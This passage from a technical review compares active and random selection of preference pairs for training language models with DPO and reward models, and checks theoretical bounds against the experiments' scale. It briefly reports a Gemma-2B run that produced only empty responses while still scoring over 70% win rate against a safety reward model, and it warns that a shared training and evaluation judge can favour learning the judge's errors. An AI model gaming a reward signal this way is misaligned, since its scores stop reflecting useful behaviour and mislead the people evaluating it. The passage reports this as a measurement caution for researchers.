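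Win rates alone can also be misleading. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model for safety, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the win rate was above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. For Gemma-2B with Beaver on the harmlessness task, random selection lowered accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while active selection left it almost unchanged. One collapsed run and two normal ones would produce about the same average and standard deviation as random selection did.

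Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable in fragile cases. The evidence is weak, because Gemma-2B's accuracy fell by more than nine points on average under both methods on the instruction-following task with a different judge.

Active selection also took about 181 seconds per cycle of selecting and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra three minutes matter a lot when an AI judge answers almost immediately, but they would hardly matter if people had to judge 64 pairs per cycle and took a minute over each, provided the selected pairs were more useful.

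### Pairs with a large difference in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared many selection rules under the same conditions. They had 30 open language models from 12 families answer about 60,000 prompts. Each rule chose two responses per prompt, and a language model judged which was better. They then used each dataset to train the same eight-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, once as a policy with DPO and once as a reward model.

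The policy score averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general chat. The reward model score comes from RewardBench 2, a standard test. The table shows the gain over the untrained starting point.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose outcome is most uncertain to the learner | 0.016 | 0.297 |
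| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One that could be the best and one that could be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest plausible win probability | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | A response from a large Qwen model and one from a small one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat policy differences below 0.008 and reward model differences below 0.02 as noise. InfoMax, the method closest to the uncertainty rule in the theory, did worse than random selection for the policy, and its advantage for the reward model was just under the 0.02 threshold. Double Thompson sampling, a method for keeping regret low, did worse than random selection on both measures. It tends to compare two good responses, which is what users would want, but the resulting dataset was less useful for training another model.

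DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose, are designed to select pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset collected without active selection. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection in the policy score comes from the chat benchmark. Random selection also did much better when either of two alternatives replaced DPO, though only with large datasets.

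These results seem to contradict the argument that near-ties are the most informative comparisons, which Zhao and Jun use to justify their method. That argument is about estimating rewards, but DPO also uses each comparison to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The preferred response is a useful example for the model when it is clearly better, but when the two are almost equally good, the direction of the change is close to arbitrary.

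DeltaQwen shows that these benefits are separate. It labels the larger model's response as better without anyone judging the pair, so the label adds no information about preferences. The resulting dataset still produced the best policy in the table, but by far the worst reward model. A rule that is good for DPO may therefore be a poor way to learn what people want.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, apply a similar idea to prompts. They sample n responses to a prompt, let a reward model predict the probability p that each would beat each other, and calculate

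preference variance = average of (p − ½)² over all pairs.

For three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the variance of the preference probability across pairs of different responses is 0.084. It would be zero if all three were equally good. The gradient of the DPO loss for a prompt is provably at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, computed with the policy's implicit rewards, so prompts with little variance can barely change the model. The proof splits the pairs into those whose preference probability is within some distance c of ½ and those farther away. The near pairs contribute at most order c to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the far pairs are at most a fraction variance/c² of the total. Choosing c to balance the two contributions gives the cube root.

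In practice, the variance comes from a separate reward model, so a second theorem adds an error term. Part of that term is twice the largest difference between the separate model's rewards and the policy's implicit ones. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all its implicit rewards are zero. If the largest reward has size 1, this part of the error term is 2, while the variance cannot exceed 0.25. The theorem therefore cannot show which prompts are useful at that stage.

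In Guo and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, prompts with high variance generally produced better models than random prompts. On UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels as human annotations, but they come from an AI judge.

### Why the studies disagree

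Asghari and colleagues and Oh and colleagues reach different conclusions partly because they use different baselines. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving relative to offline training, while both methods in *Random Is Hard to Beat* are online. Updating the model during collection may bring most of the benefit, with the choice of pairs adding less. This would fit the 2017 results, although Asghari and colleagues did find a further gain from selection.

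The studies also differ in what they select and how they use it:

| Study | Source of the responses | What the rule looks for | What the comparisons train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 samples from the current model | Disagreement among 100 reward estimates | A reward model, which then scores new responses |
| Oh and colleagues | Several samples from the current model | Unpredictable responses with a large implied reward difference | The policy, through DPO |
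| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | Uncertainty, high quality or a large quality difference, depending on the rule | A policy through DPO, and a separate reward model |

Model size is unlikely to be the main reason. The largest model in the negative study has seven billion parameters, compared with nine billion in the positive one. Melikidze and colleagues found both large gains and clear losses with a single eight-billion-parameter model by changing only the rule. These results don't show what would happen with much larger models, and Oh and colleagues note that their conclusion might not hold at 70 billion parameters or more.

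The uncertainty estimate matters more. High entropy means that a model could write many different responses, but it may already be clear which of them people would prefer. A large implied reward difference suggests that the model already predicts the preference with confidence. The study with the negative result therefore doesn't test a rule like that of Asghari and colleagues, which selects comparisons on which reward estimates disagree.

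Even with a good uncertainty estimate, active selection may not beat random selection. Melikidze and colleagues also use an ensemble, but InfoMax did worse than random selection when DPO trained directly on its pairs. The same pairs were at least as good as random ones for training a reward model. Asghari and colleagues use comparisons to improve a reward model, then use that model to choose clear examples of better and worse responses for training the policy. Their method can therefore learn from an ambiguous pair without relying on that pair alone to improve the policy.

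Looking for large differences may have worked in one study and failed in the other because the responses came from different sources. Among 30 models of very different sizes, a large predicted difference is usually real. Among several samples from one model, true differences are smaller, so the largest predicted difference is more likely to be an error. Neither study tested this directly by applying the same rule to both kinds of pool.

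The labeller is another possible cause, because all these language-model experiments used simulated preferences. Asghari and colleagues used the same judge for training and evaluation, as did Oh and colleagues in their experiments with GPT-5. When the same judge is used for both, a method that learns the judge's errors faster will also appear more efficient.

The best evidence on how much human labels differ from simulated ones is still from 2017. Christiano and colleagues found that on robot tasks, human labels were between 50% and 100% as efficient as simulated ones. On Atari games, human labels often gave results comparable to those from 40% fewer simulated labels. One explanation the researchers gave is that people labelled at an uneven rate, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. The study did not compare random and active selection with human labellers, so these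 figures don't show whether human errors would reduce the benefit of active selection.

A more decisive experiment would test offline and online updating, each with random and ensemble-based selection, and repeat all four combinations with DPO and with a separate reward model. Every version would need the same number of policy updates, and human raters who took no part in the training would judge the results. For now, the evidence for updating during collection is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of choosing pairs.

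### The bounds at the size of the experiments

The theorems cannot settle the disagreement, because their bounds are far too large at the size of these experiments. For active collection, the bound on the sub-optimality gap is of order d√(κ/T). Li and colleagues use d = 4,096 features and up to T = 30,000 comparisons. The smallest possible value of κ is 4, which gives

4,096 × √(4/30,000) ≈ 47.

If B = L = 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can have a gap above 2. The bound is more than 20 times that. The calculation also understates the bound, because it omits constants and logarithms and uses κ = 4. With B = L = 1, the largest κ is about 9.5, which raises the result to 73. For the 6,400 comparisons in the selection experiment, the result is 102 even with κ = 4.

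The bound for deployment has the same problem. With κ = 4, d√(κT) is about 1.4 million over 30,000 rounds, but even a system that always gave the worst possible responses would have a regret of at most 60,000.

For the active bound to fall below 2 at κ = 4, the learner would need about 17 million comparisons. A bound of 0.1 would take almost seven billion. Fewer features would help more:

| Features d | Bound with 30,000 comparisons and κ = 4 |
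|---|---|
| 4,096 | 47 |
| 512 | 5.9 |
| 173 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.6 |

Real features may vary mostly in a few directions, so that the problem behaves as if d were much smaller. This could help explain why reward models learn from a few thousand comparisons. But a developer would have to show that the remaining directions don't affect the reward, which the theorem does not assume.

With the theorem's λ of about 1.1 million, the estimate would also stay close to its starting point. Even if all 30,000 answers pushed the estimate in the same direction, it would move by only about 0.12, while the true weights can have norm 1. The accuracy of around 70% comes from the practical version of the algorithm, which the theorem does not cover.

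### What a numerically empty bound can still teach

A method with a bound of 47 may still work well, but the bound is too loose to rule out bad performance. Comparing two methods' bounds is also a poor way to predict which will do better, because the proof for one may be less precise. For example, Li and colleagues removed a factor of √κ from the bounds for passive and deployment-time collection through analysis alone.

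The proofs still help identify what can go wrong. For example, the failure that occurs when nobody compares response C does not depend on the constants. The bound also shows that new comparisons should help most in the directions that the data barely cover.

This also suggests that active selection should have the largest advantage where random sampling rarely produces the comparisons that matter. The clearest case in the theory is a rare prompt that needs different information from the common ones, with the policy judged by its worst prompt. The language-model experiments mostly report averages over many prompts, such as accuracy, win rate or benchmark scores. If one prompt in a thousand is of this rare kind, getting all of them wrong lowers average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the error in any accuracy that Li and colleagues report. A developer could test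 the theory by adding a small group of such prompts to the pool and reporting the results for that group separately.
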